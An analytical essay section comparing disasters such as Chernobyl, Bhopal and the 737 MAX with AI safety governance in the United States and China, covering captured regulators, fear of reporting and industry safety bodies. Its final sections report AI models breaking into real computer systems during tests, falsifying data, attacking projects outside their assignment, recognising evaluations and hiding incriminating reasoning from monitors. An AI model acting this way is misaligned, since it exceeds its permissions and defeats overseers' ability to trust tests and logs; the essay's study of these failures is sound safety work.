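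### Regulators who depend on the industry

Soviet authorities approved the RBMK reactor even though it violated many of the country's own safety standards. In 1986, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was three years old and belonged to the same part of the state that built the plants and generated the electricity. It had no legal basis of its own, few experts and little money. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the Soviet system had no independent regulator able to resist the pressure to produce.

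A regulator can lose its independence even if it and the industry are not part of the same state apparatus. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty data. During development, Boeing had given MCAS more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues report that Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When FAA engineers objected, their managers overruled them.

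*Unsafe at any AUC*, a study by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) of what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, reports that Boeing had also argued to regulators that a similar system already worked well on a military tanker. The version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots, which left them in much the same position as the operators at Chernobyl.

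AI has both kinds of dependence. In the United States, the companies write most of the safety tests, run them and decide what the results mean. Outside evaluators need a company's permission to get access. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about press reports that the company may have limited an independent audit of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator also has less expertise than the company, because people mostly learn how frontier models behave by building them, and the gap tends to grow.

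The Chinese state has more power over its companies, and it has written many rules for AI. But the same government that supervises AI also wants 70 percent adoption. The China Media Project noted that when the Cyberspace Administration of China released a new safety framework, an official commentary said it would help to "gain international trust" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. A regulator with this aim might enforce the rules strictly, since an accident would damage exports, but it might also prefer to keep any accident secret.

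This cause applies fully to both the United States and China. American oversight of AI resembles the FAA's oversight of Boeing, while China's is closer to the Soviet system, in which the state supervised its own plans for growth.

### The same drift in American organisations

Boeing's crashes suggest that these causes are not peculiar to authoritarian states. Barkett and colleagues make the case more fully by comparing the 737 MAX with *Challenger* and Three Mile Island. They find four things that pushed these organisations towards failure: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, information that stays in one part of an organisation, and overseers who lose their independence. Only reassurance from past success is not among the causes discussed so far, but Chernobyl offers an example of it in the letter's remark that nobody had ever seen the effect in a full shutdown.

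On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against launching in freezing weather because the seals might fail. Officials overruled them. NASA had once expected engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but by then it expected anyone who wanted a delay to prove that the launch was dangerous. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to dealing with small faults informally, so reports never reached the people who could have seen a pattern.

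Barkett and colleagues think AI companies show all four tendencies at once. A safety team that wants to delay a model has to persuade managers who are watching competitors. A model that passes its tests and causes no visible trouble makes the next release easier to approve. Kroll and colleagues looked at a wider set of disasters, including Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, and found similar preconditions throughout the information technology industry. They list cultures of "no bad news", constant rush work and weak internal controls. They also reject the idea that such disasters are freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards beforehand in the cases they studied.

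This evidence does not prove that AI companies are drifting. Barkett and colleagues admit that it would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. In February 2026, for example, Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said that its research was "wrapping up". That could be a sign of drift or an ordinary reorganisation. Barkett and colleagues propose reading successive versions of each company's safety policy as a better test. The changes should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, and competitors' releases if it is drifting.

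The two studies show that democracies are not immune, but they cannot show that democracies and authoritarian states face equal risk. Barkett and colleagues chose cases that investigators had exhaustively documented, which favours countries where investigators can publish. They also say that they partly conflate companies and states, and leave it to later research to compare how safety commitments erode under each.

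Their list does leave out fear, which supporters of the claim about authoritarian states consider a central cause. In all three American disasters, people did raise their concerns through the proper channels, but their superiors overruled them.

### Fear of punishment for bad news

After Chernobyl, Dyatlov spent four years in prison. He blamed the accident entirely on the reactor's design, and the IAEA's advisers moved much closer to his view, though they still thought the operators had behaved badly. The Soviet commission contrasted his treatment with that of E. R. Frederick, an operator who made two wrong decisions at Three Mile Island. Nobody prosecuted Frederick, and he wrote openly about his mistakes so that engineers could design for them. In China, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness.

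Someone who thinks only about their own career will report a problem when

penalty for reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for having stayed silent

Chinese aviation officials got more incidents reported by raising the penalty for not reporting them. This may work less well in AI because incidents are easier to hide. A crashed aircraft is hard to conceal, but a model that behaves strangely in an internal test leaves only a log that perhaps three people have read. If nobody else is likely to find out, even a small penalty for those who do report can keep people quiet.

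American AI researchers have reason to worry about that penalty. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 9, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what they had done.

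ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

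Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have sensible confidentiality rules and a safety researcher can break them while trying to do the job properly. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared. But the effect on their colleagues may not depend on who is right. Anyone at OpenAI who is thinking of telling an evaluator about a problem now knows of three people who lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information. The three researchers feared that the way people talked about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made open disagreement harder.

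Similar complaints go back some years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a security memo, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

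So fear of punishment exists in American laboratories too, but in the United States the press can report dismissals and legislators can ask questions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals first. By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had also covered them, along with the finding of OpenAI's internal investigation that the three had mishandled information. The dismissals were therefore public a week before OpenAI posted its statement of October 9. In August, Representative Casar's office (2026) had released a letter in which members of Congress complained that OpenAI had not published the logs of the Hugging Face incident.

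Employees can also raise safety concerns through the courts. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued in California, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents even if the employee loses.

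California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a superior. It does not list outside evaluators as recipients of such reports, so it may not protect someone who reports to an evaluator such as METR.

On paper, China's Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers for reporting hazards, though legislators wrote it mainly for places like mines and factories. But Chinese censors can remove a news story, the courts answer to the Communist Party, and no opposition politician will demand the company's logs. If a Chinese laboratory dismissed three safety researchers for talking to an evaluator, we might never hear of it.

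I think the fear of reporting bad news transfers fully, in the sense that AI employees can lose their jobs over it just as operators and doctors could. Its strength inside Chinese AI companies is unknown. The political system probably matters more for this cause than for the other three, because an American employee who loses the argument inside the company can continue it outside. However, being able to do so did not keep the three researchers in their jobs.

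| Cause | Physical cases | Counterpart in AI | Does it transfer? | Peculiar to authoritarian states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a hazard withheld from operators | Chernobyl, Boeing 737 MAX | A developer knows of a dangerous behaviour and users do not | Partly: fully for secret models, hardly at all for open ones | No, but state secrecy makes it worse |
| Output targets and haste | Chernobyl, *Challenger* | Adoption targets, competition between companies | Fully for deployment, partly for training frontier models | No |
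| Regulators who depend on those they regulate | Soviet nuclear regulator, FAA | Companies that test their own models, a state that supervises what it promotes | Fully | No, though the dependence takes a different form |
| Fear of punishment for bad news | Chernobyl, COVID in Wuhan | Safety staff who risk dismissal | Fully, but its strength in Chinese companies is unknown | No, but employees there have far fewer outlets |

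## Testing whether what made some industries safe is available for AI

Chinese airlines in the early 1990s had nearly all the conditions that pessimists now worry about in Chinese AI. They were growing fast, their staff were afraid to report mistakes, and the state that owned them also regulated them. Until the 1980s, the regulator had itself run the country's only airline. Yet the airlines became so much safer that the FAA pointed to China as a model when it was helping India improve its aviation safety, Ding told AI2050.

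Ding and Li think much of the credit belongs to foreign companies, which helped out of self-interest. They use the term *reputation collective* for an industry body that helps its weakest members because an accident at one of them damages all the others. Where a collective works, other companies do some of what the press, courts and voters do in a democracy.

### What foreign operators did for Chinese reactors

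Chernobyl hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy then closed its plants, although they had not had an accident. In 1989 the world's operators, including the Soviet ones, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Every company that runs commercial power reactors now belongs to it.

A member plant sends WANO figures, such as its unplanned shutdowns and its workers' radiation doses, and can then compare itself with other plants. Every few years a team of engineers from other operators watches the staff at work for a couple of weeks and tells the managers what they are doing badly. WANO also grades the plant and, if it is weak, sends people who have dealt with the same problems elsewhere. WANO gave such help to Qinshan, the plant south of Shanghai where China built the first power reactor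 of its own design. That reactor shut down for more than a year from mid-1998 for major repairs.

WANO keeps its grades and reports confidential. American operators have a similar confidential body, which they set up after Three Mile Island. Ding told AI2050 that a badly run plant may refuse to submit its figures if the public will see them, but will be more willing if only its peers will. In the industries he has studied, private shaming seems to work better than public shaming, which counts against the view that safety depends on a free press.

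Foreigners also came as business partners. At Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, China bought French reactors and sent its future operators to train at French plants. The builders left out many of the steel reinforcing bars, and workers noticed only after the containment structure was finished. *A nuclear industry wake-up call* (Clifford, 2011) reports that the public learned of this only because the Hong Kong partner, CLP, insisted. Daya Bay is an argument for publicity, whereas WANO depends on confidentiality, but in both cases the plant had to deal with someone whose career did not depend on Chinese officials.

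### How Chinese aviation made people report

Chinese aviation's heavier penalty for silence could work only if what pilots and mechanics concealed was likely to be discovered. Suppose reporting a hard landing costs a pilot 1,000 yuan, and concealing it costs 5,000 if anyone finds out. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, concealment costs 500 yuan on average, so a pilot who cares only about money says nothing. With a 50 percent chance, it costs 2,500 on average, so the pilot reports the landing. Since the late 1990s, China's regulator has required airliners to carry recorders whose data the airline can easily read after a flight, so the airline can detect a hard landing even if the pilot doesn't report it.

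The rule probably works less well for concerns that leave no trace. If a mechanic suspects a procedure is unsafe and says nothing, nobody can prove that he suspected it. A penalty for silence therefore gives him no reason to speak, but the American practice of protecting people who report does.

Foreign companies checked Chinese airlines too. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, began auditing airlines against common safety standards, and it later made passing the audit a condition of membership. An airline that sells seats on a Chinese partner's flights puts its own name on the ticket, so it has a reason to care how the partner maintains its aircraft. Boeing and Airbus trained Chinese pilots and mechanics, partly because a crash is bad for the manufacturer no matter who was flying.

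### How strong Ding and Li's evidence is

Ding and Li's comparison of nuclear power, aviation and chemicals uses interviews and 263 recorded engagements with Chinese industry. They concede other explanations: Chinese regulators became stronger, airlines bought newer aircraft, and the country's leaders took an interest in safety.

Other work on nuclear power supports a mixed explanation. Brandt and Rawski (2019) credit both domestic upgrading and international cooperation for China's rapid progress, and describe the strength of its nuclear safety oversight as one of the industry's surprising features. A Chinese government white paper on nuclear safety lists eight "pillars" of the country's system, including industry self-discipline and international cooperation, but the list does little to show which mattered most.

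The 263 engagements show that foreigners and Chinese companies had a lot of contact, but not what the contact achieved. Foreign experts' help would look less useful than it was if they mostly visited the weakest plants, and more useful if they mostly visited plants whose managers already wanted to improve. Ding and Li were also unable to interview Chinese practitioners, who could best explain why a Chinese manager changed a procedure, and foreigners who worked for years to make China safer may overrate their own influence.

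The aviation incident rate fell between 1994 and 2008, but the trade body's audits began only in 2003, so they cannot explain any improvement before then.

Coal fits the theory less well. Deaths in Chinese mines fell enormously although the industry had thousands of operators and no foreign body with a stake in its reputation. The central government closed many small mines, and China was getting richer. Foreign help is therefore not necessary for a large improvement, although it may have made reactors and aircraft safer than the Chinese state could have made them alone.

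### Why chemicals improved less

The chemical industry has its own safety programme, Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985, the year after Bhopal. But China has about 30,000 small and medium-sized chemical firms, and reviewing each of them once every four years would take 7,500 visits a year, or about 20 a day. China's nuclear power stations stand on only about 20 sites, so reviewing them at the same interval takes about five visits a year.

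Large chemical companies also have less reason than airlines to pay for those visits. When a small plant in Jiangsu explodes, few people abroad learn its name, and a German or American manufacturer can truthfully say it has no connection to such plants. An airline that sells tickets for another carrier's flights can't dismiss that carrier's crash as easily.

| Condition | Reactors | Airlines | Chemicals |
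|---|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Yes | Yes | No |
| An accident harms every firm's reputation | Strongly | Fairly strongly | Weakly for small firms |
| Foreigners inspect | WANO reviews | Trade-body audits, partner airlines | Mainly at plants with foreign owners |
| Suppliers train the buyer | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The central government wants safety | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it relies on local officials |

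Reactors and airlines meet all five conditions, and chemicals fall short on nearly all of them. Because each industry meets either all or almost none of the conditions, the three cannot show which condition made reactors and airlines safe. The coal industry's record suggests that what the central government wants matters a great deal, and that a government can sometimes reduce the number of operators itself.

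### Whether AI meets the conditions

China has few developers of frontier models, and until recently their number was falling. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai featured more than 100 models, and that the number has since dropped dramatically. But Osawa reports in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have started building their own models. Even so, a team of reviewers could visit every serious Chinese developer in a year.

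The companies that use AI models are harder to track than the ones that train them. Anyone who downloads an open model and connects it to a factory or a payment system becomes an operator, usually without the developer's knowledge. In this respect, training resembles nuclear power, while deployment resembles the chemical industry. A government also can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, the way it can close a small mine.

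It is less clear whether one company's AI accident would hurt the others. The popularity of the phrase "Chernobyl moment" suggests many people in the field expect it would. But nuclear operators in different countries rarely compete for customers, while AI developers compete everywhere. If a Chinese model caused a disaster, the public might lose trust in American companies too, or those companies might sell more of their own models as the safe alternative. AI developers would form a reputation collective only if the loss of trust outweighed the extra sales.

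WANO, its American predecessor and Responsible Care were all formed after disasters. Ding told AI2050 that severe loss of life has usually prompted the creation of new safety bodies, and that AI had not had an accident of that kind. China's good records in nuclear power and aviation come from industries in which other countries had already had terrible accidents. AI developers may not organise until such an accident happens, in which case their collective would form too late to prevent the first one.

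For now, the closest thing to WANO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its *Membership* page lists six members, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to it. Applicants must show that they already have processes for reviewing their models' safety and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. These rules would keep out the careless developers that most need help, whereas WANO took in the operators of Chernobyl.

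The Forum does some of what a reputation collective does among its members. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to act autonomously, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, according to its *Progress Update*. It has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use. The scale would let companies compare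 jailbreaks, but it would not grade the companies themselves, as WANO does with operators.

The Forum's members are mostly defensive towards Chinese developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from American models. The law may also discourage members from helping. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Advice on AI safety can also reveal what a model can do and how its maker trained it, while advice on maintaining a reactor's valves reveals much less.

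A broader group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The original 16 signatories included one Chinese developer, Zhipu, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more Chinese companies had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with frameworks, none of them Chinese. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed but not published frameworks.

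France's Mistral and America's Inflection had not published either, while Abu Dhabi's G42 had, so the list does not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had never signed. The commitments rely on companies to publish documents about themselves, and nobody visits to check whether staff follow them.

China has its own AI safety association, but a national body cannot provide foreign inspection. Some Chinese participants might accept such inspection. Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai supported, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluations like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. In September, Washington and Beijing were exploring ways to manage AI's risks while competing over models, chips and supply chains, according to CNA's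 *US-China AI race* (2026). In December, Chinese AI experts rejected American calls to slow down but favoured safety measures and global cooperation, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). These positions leave room for inspection, but no foreign team yet inspects Chinese AI laboratories the way WANO inspects the control rooms of Chinese nuclear plants. Foreigners who download and test open models learn about the product but very little about how the company behaves when a test goes badly.

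AI also lacks suppliers who train the buyer. China builds its own models, and the American government restricts the sale of the chips they run on. Several people in Shanghai argued that these restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. They have a motive to say this, since they want more chips, but their argument fits McLean and Whang's finding that sanctions raised the damage from accidents in nondemocratic countries.

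China may be the supplier for other authoritarian states. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. Russia, Belarus and Venezuela are reportedly among the founders of a new Chinese-led AI organisation. If the training covers how to test and monitor models, these states could get from China some of what China got from France, though Chinese developers would first need good practice of their own.

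The Chinese government's goals are hardest to judge. It clearly wanted safe reactors and aircraft. In AI, Graylin and colleagues found that regulators use "safety" mainly to mean control of information, and that laboratories treat safety as compliance with rules. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. The state has the means to require more of the laboratories, and it now owns part of DeepSeek.

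An authoritarian government could also copy the rule that worked in aviation. AI agents already leave logs, which could serve the same purpose as flight recorders if companies were required to keep them and someone outside the company read a sample. Defining what companies must report is harder, because a strange answer from a chatbot is less obviously an incident than a hard landing. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a definition for the United States. Before releasing a model, a developer would write out the argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering it. The scheme does not require a democracy, but a developer who feared the penalties might write an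 argument too vague for any event to weaken.

Frontier developers in China meet the first condition and could meet the last. Shared reputation is uncertain, and foreign inspection and supplier training are missing. American developers are somewhat better placed because they have the Forum, but they also lack anything like WANO's visits. China's success with reactors and airlines shows that an authoritarian state can make a dangerous industry much safer, but its AI developers can't get most of the foreign help those industries had.

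### Running a stolen model

A state that steals a model is in an even worse position. When China imported reactors, the sellers also supplied training and advice, and foreign engineers kept coming back to inspect. A thief gets only the weights, without the programs that screen users' requests, the records of how the model misbehaved in testing, or the staff who remember what they tried. If the developer later finds and corrects a dangerous behaviour, the stolen copy does not receive the correction.

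The thief does have some advantages over someone who steals a reactor design. Many developers publish long accounts of their safety tests, and anyone who has the weights can run more. The weights also retain what the model learned in safety training until someone removes it. In this respect, a stolen model may be safer than a copy made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. According to Meserole, distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

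Secrecy does more damage than the missing documents. An operator cannot invite foreign reviewers to look at a model it is not supposed to have, or ask the developer why the model is behaving oddly. Even inside the government, few people will know that the programme exists. An engineer who finds a problem may be forbidden to describe it to a colleague who has already solved it. Soviet officials similarly kept the real cause of the Leningrad accident from the people who ran the same kind of reactor.

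Bhopal is the best-known case of people running a dangerous technology without the safety practice of the company that created it. The pesticide plant there belonged to an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The last American manager left at the end of 1982. By December 1984 the plant was losing money. Its managers had switched off the liquid's refrigeration, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralise it was on standby. Water then got into a tank and reacted violently with the liquid, and about 40 tonnes of gas drifted over the city at night.

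The comparison with a stolen model holds in one important way. The subsidiary had the process and the equipment, but it let the safeguards lapse because they cost money every day and seemed to do nothing. Someone running a stolen model might skip monitoring for the same reason, especially if they never saw the failures that led the developer to introduce it.

The comparison fails in other ways. Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company and had the right to inspect the plant. Its American inspectors did so in 1982 and found serious hazards, including the possibility of a toxic release. So the originator was present and knew about the danger, but did not make sure the plant became safe. Its practice at home was also unreliable. In August 1985, a leak at its sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital.

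India was also a democracy with a free press. From 1982 a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published warnings that the Bhopal plant could destroy the city, and the authorities did not act on them. Bhopal therefore shows that a free press and a foreign owner with the right to inspect don't always prevent an accident that kills thousands of people, but it can't show how much more dangerous a technology becomes when both are absent.

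The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, comes closer to actual theft. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold them to Iran. Iran's first machines broke down often, as one would expect when people work from stolen drawings without the designers' help. But a centrifuge that breaks mostly destroys only itself and perhaps its neighbours, so Iranian engineers could learn from each failure. Someone with a stolen frontier model could learn the same way only if its early failures were equally contained. They might be if the model draws up plans on an isolated computer, but not if it carries out cyberattacks over the internet.

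These problems come from theft and secrecy, so a democracy's intelligence agency would face them too if it ran a stolen model. At present American agencies have less reason to steal one, since the strongest models are American and many of the best Chinese ones are free to download.

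## Allowing for failures that go unseen and hazards that are poorly understood

A secret programme leaves no public accident record at all, and even an open one leaves an incomplete record. An incident enters the record only if someone notices it and then tells outsiders:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of noticing × chance of disclosing

Suppose an operator averages ten incidents a year, notices half of them and discloses 80 percent of those it notices. Outsiders will count an average of 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 a year. A second operator averages 20 incidents a year, notices 40 percent and discloses a tenth of those, so outsiders will count an average of 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8. The second operator has twice as many incidents but looks five times safer. If incidents happen independently, outsiders will see no incidents from the second operator in 45 percent of years, compared with 2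 percent for the first.

*Disclosure bias* is the error of assuming that whoever reports more incidents has more of them. In comparisons of published AI incidents, it would usually favour China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 3.6 percent, or about 31, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). That figure is low even though many of the releases, which average about 95 per developer, were presumably minor versions that nobody would test separately.

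Pessimists can misuse the formula too. We estimate the true number of incidents by dividing the recorded number by both chances, which are usually unknown. If the product of the two chances could be anything from 2 to 50 percent, one recorded incident could mean two true incidents or 50. Someone who picks 2 percent because the country is authoritarian is assuming the conclusion they wanted to prove.

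The two chances also affect each other, because people who don't want to report a problem have a reason not to look for it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. The companies and regulators had followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

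Outsiders have a decent chance of noticing the worst physical accidents. On the morning of April 28, 1986, two days after Chernobyl exploded, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes soon worked out that the fallout had come from the Soviet Union, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. When an AI model is faulty, other countries may have nothing to measure. If a ministry's model writes security holes into the software it produces, the only evidence that the model was responsible may be in the ministry's logs.

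### Escapes from laboratories

Biological laboratories are a closer match to AI than reactors are in this respect. Escaped pathogens are invisible, people fall ill days or weeks later, and the doctors who treat them often don't know that a laboratory was involved.

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores, probably less than a gram, escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next shift had started the machinery without a new one. At least 66 people died. A local pathologist, Faina Abramova, recognised anthrax on April 10, about a week after the leak, but officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB took away hospital records.

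Western newspapers reported on the outbreak within a year, and the American government asked for an explanation. Soviet doctors were still giving American scientists the meat story in 1988. Some of the Americans, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992, 13 years after the diagnosis, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the leak, acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team that went to the city and worked out where the victims had been on April 2. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Abramova and a colleague had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

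By contrast, nobody noticed the leak in Lanzhou, in northwest China, for months. In July and August 2019, a factory there was making an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes fever and joint pain and can become chronic. The factory used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live bacteria, and the wind carried them to a veterinary research institute. The leak was discovered in November, when students at the institute tested positive. Luckily, some of the people downwind knew how to test for the disease.

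In late December, officials reported 181 infections at the institute and blamed the factory's disinfectant. The city did not announce until September 2020 that 3,245 people had tested positive, and the total reached 10,528 by the end of November. It took about four months to notice the leak, another month to name the correct cause, and nearly a year more to report how many people it had infected. COVID surely explains some of the last delay, but outsiders can't tell how much.

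Both governments were one-party states, but the Soviet government concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk leak for 13 years, while the Chinese government concealed the cause of the Lanzhou leak for about a month. The obvious difference is that Sverdlovsk was a secret weapons facility that violated a treaty, and the Lanzhou factory made vaccines for livestock. A Chinese company's chatbot is more like the Lanzhou factory, and a military AI programme is more like Sverdlovsk.

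An American case shows that a failure can go unnoticed even where disclosure works. For about a decade, an army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples that it thought it had killed with radiation. Some were still alive. The samples had gone to nearly 200 laboratories by May 2015, when a private company in Maryland found that its sample could still grow. The Pentagon told the public within a week. Nobody fell ill, which made the mistake easier to admit.

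In all three cases, people outside the organisation responsible found the physical evidence, which they could do because bacteria can be cultured regardless of who owns them. When a developer keeps a model on its own computers, outsiders depend almost entirely on what the developer notices and chooses to show them.

### When the developer is looking

Anthropic's search of its own logs in 2026 gives a rare measurement of how well a willing developer notices failures. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and disclosed three on July 30. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic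 then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. It found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

Biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If the catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals, and *m* are in both, the population is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

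Anthropic's first search found three cases, and the wider one found four, including the first three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that the first search caught three-quarters of the cases and none remain. But the method requires the two searches to be independent, and AI did much of the reading in both. Both would miss any misbehaviour that the reviewing model failed to recognise. The wider search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would not have found other kinds of failure.

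Anthropic could at least search, because the models had left evidence. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, but he warns that logs will stop helping if a model can tamper with them.

Missing safeguards are harder to notice than break-ins because they can be missing without anything happening. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a report in August 2026.

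Willing developers also have reasons to withhold some information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's findings depended on it, a warning that readers of Soviet reports on Sverdlovsk did not get.

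### Models that recognise a test

Developers could catch more failures by testing before release, but only if a model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test, or writes that it suspects one. Researchers most often measure it by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

The best-known recent figure is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent at the maximum reasoning setting. OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports both figures. 新智元 compares the 41.1 percent with 27.7 percent for the "previous generation", but the lower figure is for GPT-5.5, not Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.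 Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so its tests cannot show how much awareness increased from Sol to Astra.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for the work.

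OpenAI has a partial answer to this doubt. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had both models continue them in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 percent. Astra took 53 percent fewer actions than Sol that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had voiced suspicion of a test, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. Suspicion that Astra did not write down could still explain it, because OpenAI also found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did.

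A model that suspects it is being tested can look worse than it is, as well as better. In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment, and its reasoning often mentioned that they might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the projects were fake, the result is weak evidence about what it would do to real ones. However, other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before breaking into them.

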